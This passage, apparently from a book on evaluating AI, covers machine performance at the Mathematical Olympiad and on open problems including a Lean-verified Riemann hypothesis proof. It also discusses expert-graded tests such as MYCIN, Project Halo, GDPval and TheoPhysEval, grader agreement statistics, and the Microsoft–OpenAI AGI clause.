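A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal, using a different method. Their models read the problems and wrote proofs in ordinary English within the contestants' time limit. Google used a version of Gemini Deep Think, a general-purpose model, although it also gave the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on Olympiad questions. OpenAI used an experimental reasoning model without tools or internet access.

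Both models solved problems 1 to 5 but failed on problem 6, which was to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. The programmer Simon Willison notes that only six of the 630 human contestants got full marks on it.

Different judges graded Google's and OpenAI's solutions. According to IT-Online, Google was in the first group of companies whose results IMO coordinators graded by the criteria they use for students. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's 35 points. OpenAI asked three former medallists to mark its proofs. The difference in judges matters little to whether the proofs are right, because both companies published their solutions and any mathematician could check them.

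According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Dolinar also said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods" used to produce the models' solutions, including the computing power and any human involvement. *IMO 2025* (2025), a first-hand account of the contest, calls talk of "officially graded" solutions misrepresentation at best, because consulting a few individual coordinators is not the same as marking through channels that all the officials endorse. It calls for an arbiter outside the companies to set and publish the test conditions.

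The mathematician Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, argued for such conditions with a thought experiment in which a team gets several days, its leader rewords the problems and offers hints, all six pupils work together, and the leader submits only the best solution, or quietly withdraws if there isn't one. Pupils who would otherwise have missed a bronze medal might then reach gold. This is a strong argument against comparing companies that have not disclosed their methods, but a weaker one against the 2025 result itself, because selection cannot produce five complete proofs from a system that cannot find them.

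### Did anyone meet the Grand Challenge?

People who had followed the challenge since 2019 soon raised objections. On the day of Google's announcement, Thaman (2025) pointed out in *gdm claims gold medal*, a thread on the challenge's forum, that the model was proprietary. Others added that it had not used Lean. OpenAI had turned down the IMO's offer of Lean versions of the problems.

| Condition | DeepMind, 2024 | DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
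|---|---|---|---|
| Enough points for gold | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contestants' time limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proofs in Lean | Three of four | No | No |
| Open source before the contest | No | No | No |

One participant in the thread suggested that the committee relax its conditions, arguing that Lean was meant to provide independent verification and the IMO's graders had now done so. Thaman replied that nobody could waive agreed criteria after the event. Buzzard then said the intent had "absolutely" been to require proof assistants and open-source methods, because he wanted to promote both.

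Shieber's principle of flexibility lets judges apply the spirit of the rules, but it does not help when people disagree about what that spirit is. For those who wanted to know whether a machine could do Olympiad mathematics, Lean was only a way to settle arguments about marking, and the models' results showed that it was unnecessary. For Buzzard, using Lean was part of the goal. His reading fits the written rules much better, so the Grand Challenge remained unmet in 2025, although a machine had achieved the goal stated in its one-line version. The later AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize offers $5 million for a gold-standard performance by a publicly shared model but, unlike the Grand Challenge, does not supply the problems in Lean.

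Within days of the other announcements, the company Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle had solved five of the six problems with machine-checked proofs in Lean. Its model was closed, so openness was the condition that the leading companies were least inclined to meet.

### The wager

In 2021 and early 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, looked for an event on which their forecasts would differ. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely. They settled on whether an AI would be able to win IMO gold by the end of 2025. Christiano put the probability under 8% and Yudkowsky over 16%.

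Yudkowsky had noticed the open-source rule and disliked it, because it could make the answer "no" even if the capability existed, so he gave his estimate for the capability alone. He won the wager on that basis with the 2025 results, but Christiano would have won under the full Grand Challenge rules.

The stake was mainly reputation. If Christiano's probability of a machine winning gold is taken as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%, an observer who trusted the two men equally beforehand should afterwards trust Yudkowsky's view twice as much as Christiano's, a gain of log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. Had no machine won gold, Christiano would have gained only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits, because both men had thought that outcome likely.

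One bit of evidence does not settle a dispute about the whole course of AI. Christiano had also put only 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem of a contest in those years, and none did under contest conditions. AlphaProof solved the sixth problem of 2024 but ran far over the time limit, and both of the 2025 models failed to solve that year's hardest problem. The best machine scores, 28 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, also look more like steady progress than a jump. Christiano was wrong about the date, but these results fit his wider picture fairly well.

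### Full marks in 2026

The 2026 contest, in Shanghai, drew 666 contestants in 117 teams, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Seven contestants scored 42, as did two Chinese AI systems, Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0 from the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote). According to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, the companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, had to submit within a set time, and sent their solutions to the IMO organisers for grading. Xiaohongshu said the rules strictly forbade human intervention.

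Deedy Das, an American investor, gave the same problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) explains that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked these four, but that much of the press treated all six results as equivalent. A language model may accept a proof with a gap that a coordinator would find. Still, with six systems reported at the maximum, the Olympiad could no longer show which was best.

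Even then, the openness condition was an obstacle. The Grand Challenge requires a model to be released before the contest starts, but Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that Xiaohongshu promised to open-source dots-note-3.0 "in the near future".

### From contest problems to open ones

Once machines had full marks at the Olympiad, the natural next yardstick was unsolved mathematics. Olympiad problems have already been solved, and a clever teenager can solve one in a few hours with school methods. An open problem may be false as stated or need a theory that does not exist, and there is no known solution to check an answer against.

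First Proof, a set of ten problems, fell between competition problems and unsolved research problems. Specialists had already solved all ten, though at least a couple had been open for years. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on the full set in February and notes that the answers, unlike those to competition problems, are hard to verify without expert review. By August OpenAI had moved on to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It reported solving each for under $2,000 at its usual prices. Willison (2026) remarked that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

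That number matters as much for open problems as a list of failed entrants does for a contest. OpenAI supplied a version of it with the next release, in October, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts cover 372 families of related results, and OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems. If each family stands for one of those problems, the model made progress on about 9% of them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took about three hours of computing with ChatGPT Pro. If the failures took as long, the model used around 32 hours of computing for each family of results, far less than the years a mathematician may spend on one such problem.

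No committee could referee 722 papers quickly, so Lean became the means of checking them, although the gold medallists of 2025 had done without it. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. The three that OpenAI withdrew for a sign error had none. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, warns that AI-generated code needs several tests before anyone relies on it. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage of the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from later in the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

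A more famous result had the same problem. In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen later showed that the Lean code did not correspond to the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

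Correct code can also prove a statement that doesn't solve the famous problem. OpenAI announced a proof of the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and presented it as part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem statement expressly excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further properties, which OpenAI had not established. Even when the challenge is a named conjecture, someone has to check that the proof meets the official problem statement.

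### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, states that the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at some complex numbers whose real part is ½. If the hypothesis is true, the primes are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be.

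Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four conditions, which amount to a pass rule for any theorem of this kind:

1. The formal statement expresses the real conjecture. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's version, long before there was a proof to fit it to.
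2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The fourth condition guards against faults in Lean, which has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to recur in another. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 modules compiled without error and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. One checker needed nearly 28 minutes to check the whole proof, so by that measure the proof would have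 broken the Grand Challenge's ten-minute rule.

The checks do not show who did the work, which is less clear here than with an Olympiad score. Alpöge chose the approach, which builds on a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method uses a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his remark that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

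An AI therefore took the decisive steps in proving the Riemann hypothesis, but did not prove it unaided. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the proof, has the same difficulty assigning credit. Its president told the BBC that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### What the medal foretold

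The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came sixteen months after the first gold-standard scores. In July 2025, few mathematicians saw those scores as a sign that anything like it was coming. Buzzard recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with his own IMO gold medal, he was no help to any of the researchers there. Scientific American pointed out that a research problem can take nine years, rather than the nine hours of the Olympiad. By October 2026, Buzzard was one of seven signatories to *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), which said that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems".

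Among people, Olympiad results predict research. The economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule found that each extra point at the IMO was associated with about 2.6% more mathematical publications later in life. But students need years to get from the contest to research, and they spend most of that time learning what other mathematicians have done. Buzzard assumed in his comparison that a machine would face the same delay. Language models probably moved from medal to research so quickly because they had already been trained on much of the literature before attempting the Olympiad, and because their makers can run them on thousands of problems at once and keep the proofs that survive checking.

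The methods behind the scores were a better guide than the scores themselves to whether AI was likely to be useful in research. In 2024, two specialised systems together scored 28 points, a silver-medal result, but people had to translate the problems for them and some solutions took days. The 35 points in 2025, a gold-medal result, came from general-purpose methods that worked in English and were not specific to school mathematics, so there was more reason to expect them to carry over to research. However, the evidence for this is a single sequence of events, and nobody can say how often a gold-standard system would have failed to progress beyond contest problems.

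The Olympiad also leaves out much of what mathematicians do. Someone else chooses the problems, and the solver has to write a proof that a marker can follow. OpenAI's model worked on problems it was given, and Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. He has admitted that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". IMO graders called Google's 2025 solutions clear and mostly easy to follow, but the Fields medallist James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof.

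## Examination by experts and verdicts by panel

In tests of AI, experts may mark a machine's work, as graders did with the Olympiad proofs, or rule on whether a machine has reached a threshold such as AGI. Marking is most convincing when the graders do not know whether a person or a machine produced the work. Such blinding cannot help with a ruling, because the experts know which system they are judging and much of the argument is about what the threshold means.

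### Ten cases of meningitis

Researchers at Stanford ran an early blind test in the 1970s on MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for serious infections. Its knowledge came from specialists, medical journals and hospital records. An earlier evaluation, on blood infections, had been hard to interpret because it was not blind and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN’s Advice*, describe a more careful attempt:

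1. A doctor who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. They had to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections.
2. Seven Stanford doctors and a medical student read a summary of each case and prescribed drugs, with no time limit and any books they liked. MYCIN worked from the same summaries. The treatment that each patient had actually received made a tenth prescription.
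3. The researchers put the ten prescriptions for each case into a standard format and a random order.
4. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions wrote their own recommendation for each case. They then rated every prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. Nobody had told them that one of the prescribers was a program.

This produced 800 ratings, 80 for each prescriber. The table counts "equivalent" and "acceptable alternative" together.

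| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, of 80 | Cases approved by most specialists, of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of five faculty members | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
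| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best-rated faculty member by only two ratings. Even if all the ratings were independent, a lead as large as MYCIN's over the faculty average would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The experiment is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists in these cases, but only weak evidence that it prescribed better.

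MYCIN's score of 65% would look poor without the human scores for comparison. The specialists often disagreed with each other, so nobody could have scored 100%. For one bacterial infection, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the specialists. The other four wanted to add a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

The last column of the table does not depend on the specialists' opinions, because laboratory tests eventually identified each infection. But it is an incomplete measure of good prescribing. The doctors who treated the patients missed nothing, partly because they tended to prescribe several broad-spectrum drugs at once. In six of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs when one or none would have been enough.

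MYCIN's task was also much narrower than a doctor's. People had examined the patients and decided what to put in the summaries, and the program could not have handled conditions outside its specialty, such as a broken leg.

### A test among colleagues

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, helped pioneer programs like MYCIN, which he called expert systems. They could match specialists at one kind of problem but would have failed a Turing test at once. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), Feigenbaum argued that Turing's game mainly tests breadth, since the judge can bring up anything in human life. He proposed a version that would test the quality of a machine's reasoning instead.

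The organisers of a Feigenbaum test choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the computer competes with a member of the US National Academies, and another member from the same field judges. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague, then tries to tell which player is the computer. The organisers can repeat the game with other pairs of Academy members, and may restrict the players to the field's technical jargon so that the computer does not need a full command of English.

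The computer passes if the judge in at least one of the three fields cannot reliably pick it out. Feigenbaum based this rule on computer scientist Jim Gray's challenge to win the imitation game 30% of the time. Turing's forecast thus became a pass mark once again, although Feigenbaum applied the fraction to fields rather than to games.

He did not say how many games to play or what "reliably" means, and the rule can be very lenient. Suppose each field has ten games, and a judge counts as reliable after at least nine correct verdicts, the lowest score that random guessing would reach less than 5% of the time. A judge who can spot the computer in 80% of games will get nine or more right only 38% of the time, and three such judges will all do so only about 5% of the time. The computer would therefore pass about 95% of such tests.

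Feigenbaum expected the main difficulty to be giving the computer enough knowledge. He proposed a separate challenge in which people would encode a beginner's understanding of a field by hand, and the program would learn the rest from more advanced texts. People could supply no more than a tenth of the new material. The program could show progress by reaching the level of a college graduate, then a master's graduate, then a PhD, before it attempted the full test. These steps would give builders the partial credit that Cohen found lacking in Turing's game. Language models later acquired most of their knowledge from text without a hand-coded start.

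### Three systems take a chemistry exam

Project Halo, which began in 2002, tested how well hand-coded knowledge could work. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer new questions across much of science and explain its answers. For a six-month pilot, it hired teams from SRI International, Cycorp and Ontoprise and gave them four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook in formal languages.

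Their systems then took an exam of 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry exam, which American high-school pupils take for college credit. Half the questions were multiple choice, and the rest required calculations or short written answers, often in several parts.

The systems could not read English, so the teams had two weeks to translate the questions into a formal language. A committee checked the translations and objected if a hypothetical student fluent in both languages could infer anything from a translation that she could not infer from the original. Vulcan's staff then ran the systems on computers that the teams could not access.

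Three chemistry professors marked all the answers. The exam had 168 separately marked parts, each worth up to one point for correctness and one for the explanation, even in the multiple-choice section. By most of the professors' marks, each system scored above 40% for correctness. The organisers compared this to a 3 on the AP exam's five-point scale, close to the human average of 2.82.

That comparison is too favourable to the systems. The professors marked only the three systems' papers, so nobody compared their answers directly with pupils' answers. Pupils also prepare for a whole course, whereas the teams had to cover only 70 pages.

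The written questions revealed weaknesses that the multiple-choice questions did not. SRI's and Ontoprise's systems got about 70% of the multiple-choice questions right, but all three systems failed badly on some questions that required reasoning about their own methods. One asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and whether the value was acceptable. The usual shortcut gives a hydrogen ion concentration of √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵), or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, which means a pH of 7.4. An acid in pure water must have a pH below 7, and the shortcut gives a higher value because it ignores the hydrogen ions from the water itself. To answer correctly, a system had to detect that the shortcut was invalid for such a dilute solution.

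The professors gave lower marks for explanations than for correctness, and they disagreed more about the explanations. Cycorp's system explained every answer it got right, but some of its explanations ran to more than 16 pages. The professors seldom found errors in these explanations but complained that trivial steps hid the important chemistry.

### Professional work, side by side

Language models can read a request in English and return a finished document, so experts can compare their work directly with a professional's. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. It includes only occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a slide deck, a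 spreadsheet or an engineering design. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

The main results come from a subset of 220 tasks. Graders from the relevant occupation saw the request and reference files and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt against the human expert's version.

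In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best on the test, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-4o, released about 15 months before the test, scored 13.7%, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*.

The score counts ties as well as wins, so a model as good as the experts would score above 50%. If two equally good workers tie in 10% of comparisons, each wins 45% and therefore "wins or ties" in 55%. The more often graders declare a tie, the higher a model has to score to match the experts.

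The grading was also only partly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but did not change the style of the work. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised a machine's work might have marked it down or been impressed by it.

Appearance affected the scores too. GPT-5 was the most accurate model but often lost because of its formatting, and more than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues instructed it to check its layouts and fix faults, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. A client would care about those squares, so graders can reasonably penalise them. But the gain came from better instructions, with no change in the model's knowledge.

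GDPval differs from a real job mainly in that each request contains everything the worker needs. Professionals often have to find out what a client wants, and the models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues left out some of the context. The tasks also exclude physical work and anything that depends on talking to other people.

OpenAI has since moved to an internal version, GDPval v2, with longer projects from fields such as consulting, finance and design. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI states in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this model leads all those it tested on GDPval v2, 6.2 percentage points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The result shows continued improvement, but a lead over an older model does not measure how the work compares with an expert's.

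Outside OpenAI, Artificial Analysis (2026) has run GDPval tasks on several models. GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 turns, or rounds of action, per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5. These figures measure how efficiently a model works, not the quality of its results.

### How far graders agree

Blind graders can still disagree. In GDPval, two people grading the same piece of work agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people picking winners by coin toss would agree half the time.

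Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for luck. If *pₒ* is the share of cases in which two graders agree and *pₑ* is the share in which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two graders, Ada and Bo, each mark the same 100 answers as acceptable or not.

| | Bo accepts | Bo rejects | Total |
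|---|---|---|---|
| Ada accepts | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Ada rejects | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Ada and Bo agree on 50 + 20 = 70 of the 100 answers, so *pₒ* is 0.70. Ada accepts 70% of answers and Bo accepts 60%. If they judged at random at those rates, both would accept 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of answers and both would reject 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, so *pₑ* is 0.54. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, so their agreement is much closer to chance than the 70% figure suggests.

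Kappa can mislead in the other direction when nearly all answers are good. If two graders accept the same 90 answers out of 100 and each rejects a different five of the rest, they agree 90% of the time. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero. It is best to report both raw agreement and kappa.

Patwardhan and colleagues did not calculate kappa, because it fits their scores less well. Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious, but a tie is closer to a win than a loss is. As a rough guide, if chance alone would produce 50% agreement, 71% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42.

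Disagreement between graders also distorts the scores. Suppose that one piece of work in each pair is better and that each grader picks it 82% of the time, independently of the others. Two graders will then agree in about 70% of cases, and a model whose work is better in 10% of tasks will win 24% of comparisons (0.10 × 0.82 + 0.90 × 0.18). Random mistakes push every score towards 50%, so a model that is far behind or far ahead of the experts looks closer to them than it is.

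Adding graders reduces the problem. With three such graders, the majority picks the better work 91% of the time. More graders do not help if they share a prejudice, such as a liking for attractive slides.

Machine grading is cheaper but introduces its own bias. OpenAI's GPT-5-based grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time. It did less well on work by OpenAI's strongest models, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers.

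### Fifty physics problems

Graders have less to disagree about when answers are numbers. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts in many areas of theoretical physics for problems with definite answers that nobody could guess or look up. They collected 50, converted nearly all the answers to numbers and published the results in October 2026. A world expert in the right speciality could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while physicists in neighbouring fields would need much longer.

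One problem concerns the Page time of a kind of black hole, roughly when information starts to come out of it. A published paper does a similar calculation in five dimensions of space and time, but the problem has only four. A solver has to find or remember the method, adapt the equations and solve them by computer, because they have no exact solution. One of the physicists who wrote that paper needed about a day to solve the problem.

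Chandra and colleagues gave five AI agents the problems with no hints. The agents could write and run programs, and they attempted the whole set once with web search and once without.

| Agent's model | Solved with web search, of 50 | Solved without, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

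With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the problems, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. No agent solved the remaining one, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. Gemini and GLM both got the Page time wrong because they used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

The agents did nearly as well without the web, even on problems that depend on detailed formulas from research papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the literature. GLM did better without search, mostly because of bad luck in the run with search, where it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and the error spread to the others. Each agent had only one attempt, so differences of a few problems mean little.

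The 49 correct answers are strong evidence that a machine can do the calculations physicists need, across more specialities than any one person knows, but weaker evidence that it can do physics research by itself. Chandra and colleagues call the problems "turn-the-crank" because a known method leads to the answer. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a simpler and equally interesting problem when the first is too hard. Asked to invent new problems, the agents dwell on details that physicists find dull. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot quantify these impressions and that other physicists may have had different experiences.

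### When the machine knows more than its examiners

GPT-6 Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the official solutions. After the physicists corrected the solutions, all of these answers proved to be right.

The corrections were justified, but checking only the disputed answers can miss other errors. Suppose six official solutions contain mistakes, and the machine makes the same mistake on two of those problems. The examiners will investigate the four where the answers differ and leave the two shared mistakes marked as correct. To estimate how many shared mistakes remain, they would have to recheck a random sample of the undisputed answers.

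Wrong official answers have affected other physics tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* had a similar problem, and *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who regraded leading physics benchmarks found faulty evaluations and models that already scored close to the maximum.

A wrong number can at least be corrected, but the problem is worse when the score is an expert's opinion, because a grader may reject good work for being unfamiliar. This was already a risk with MYCIN. For one case, a drug combination recommended at the time had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals, not yet in any textbook. MYCIN's builders had added it to the program, but a specialist who had missed those issues could have marked the recommendation wrong.

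Comparison with a human expert also stops being useful once the machine is clearly better. Feigenbaum noticed that an "ultraintelligent" computer would fail both his own test and Turing's game, because it would give itself away by offering sound theories that no human had reached yet. In GDPval, where graders choose the better work, a superior machine would win more often. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that stronger models could eventually replace the human experts as the baseline. The test could then still rank models, but it would no longer measure them against people.

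Examiners can still judge a machine that knows more than they do if checking an answer is easier than finding it. A laboratory test can confirm which infection a patient had, and a proof checker can verify a theorem that its users could not have proved. Examiners can also ask the machine to explain its answer and check each step, as Project Halo's professors did, though a long explanation may make errors hard to spot, just as it made the chemistry hard to follow in that project. None of these methods works well for a business plan or a legal strategy, whose results may take years to appear and may depend on luck.

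### The clause in the Microsoft contract

For several years, a ruling on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI could have affected a business partnership worth many billions of dollars. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Under their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through the companies' public statements and press reports.

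OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is clear enough for a mission statement but hard to use in a contract. A system that outperforms people in jobs accounting for 55% of wages but only 30% of workers would surpass humans at "most" work when measured by wages, but not by number of workers. The definition also does not specify how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may need.

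In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed the year before on a financial test for AGI. It would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

The reported wording required only the ability to generate the profits, so somebody would have had to make a forecast, even though a sum of money looks easier to verify than intelligence. The test also had poor construct validity. A company might earn $100 billion from a popular narrow product, while a competitor with a true AGI might earn much less because of price competition or because it gave the system away.

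On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel confirmed AGI, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that confirmation or through 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, so the panel's verdict mattered less than it would have under the original clause.

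The panel was a sensible answer to a conflict of interest. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so neither could be trusted to decide alone. However, the panel could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration, and the companies never made public the information that outsiders would have needed to assess its verdict:

- The members of the panel, who would choose them, and what would make them independent.
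- The evidence that OpenAI would have to provide, and whether the panel could run its own tests.
- The contractual definition of AGI that the panel would apply.
- The number of members who would have to agree.

In February 2026, the companies announced that the definition and the process were unchanged, but they still had not published either. Writers of forecasting questions sometimes leave the final decision to experts too, but they normally publish the criteria before anyone makes a prediction.

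The arrangement ended on 27 April 2026, before the panel had ruled on anything. Under the new terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. These terms replace a disputed threshold with dates and a cap on payments, which anyone can check. Willison and The Verge both interpret the change as the end of the AGI clause.

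Just over four months later, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would eventually look back on this as about the time AGI was created, adding that "it might be about this model". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that outside evaluators disagreed. Under the previous contract, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, with money depending on the verdict, but by September no one had to rule on Brockman's suggestion.

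### Days of real work

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposed a more open procedure while the clause was still in force. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) complains that companies justify claims of imminent AGI by lowering the standard for it. He thinks this misleads school pupils about which subjects are worth studying and executives about where to invest.

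In his Turing-AGI Test, the subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work that the subject can do through the computer. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

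Ng wants the judge to choose the work and keep it secret until the test begins, so that developers cannot tune their models to it. The judge would have as much freedom as in Turing's game, but the test would reward useful work instead of deception. The subject would also have to learn a job, respond to other people and improve after criticism, all of which GDPval leaves out.

Ng makes the proposal in a short letter and does not specify how many judges there should be, how skilled the human should be, or who compares the two performances. A call centre can count resolved complaints, but many jobs would need graders, who may disagree as much as those in GDPval did.

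The number of jobs tested matters most for a claim of general intelligence. A machine that can do 80% of the jobs judges might choose would pass a one-job test 80% of the time and a three-job test about half the time. To show with 95% confidence that a machine can do at least 90% of such jobs, the organisers would need it to pass 29 randomly chosen jobs without a failure. At three days each, that is 87 days of work for the machine and as many for the professionals it competes against. A large AI company could afford such a test, but a single judge with a single job could not justify the verdict Ng wants.

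## Bundles of tasks: roadmaps, forecasting questions and bets

Researchers and forecasters usually combine a handful of tasks, such as an exam, a video game and a Turing test, because a narrow program may pass any one of them. This is cheaper than testing a machine on 29 different jobs, which few organisations will pay for. Deep Blue could play chess and Watson could answer quiz clues, but neither could do the other's task. If a single system has to hold a conversation, solve mathematics problems and explore a video game, its builders can rely less on tricks that work for only one task.

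Bundles have a drawback, because a machine that must meet every condition succeeds only when it meets the last one. If machines pass three tests in 2024, 2025 and 2026 and the fourth in 2035, the date for the bundle is 2035, even if the fourth test has the least to do with intelligence. A test may also come last because nobody has bothered to run it, rather than because it is hard.

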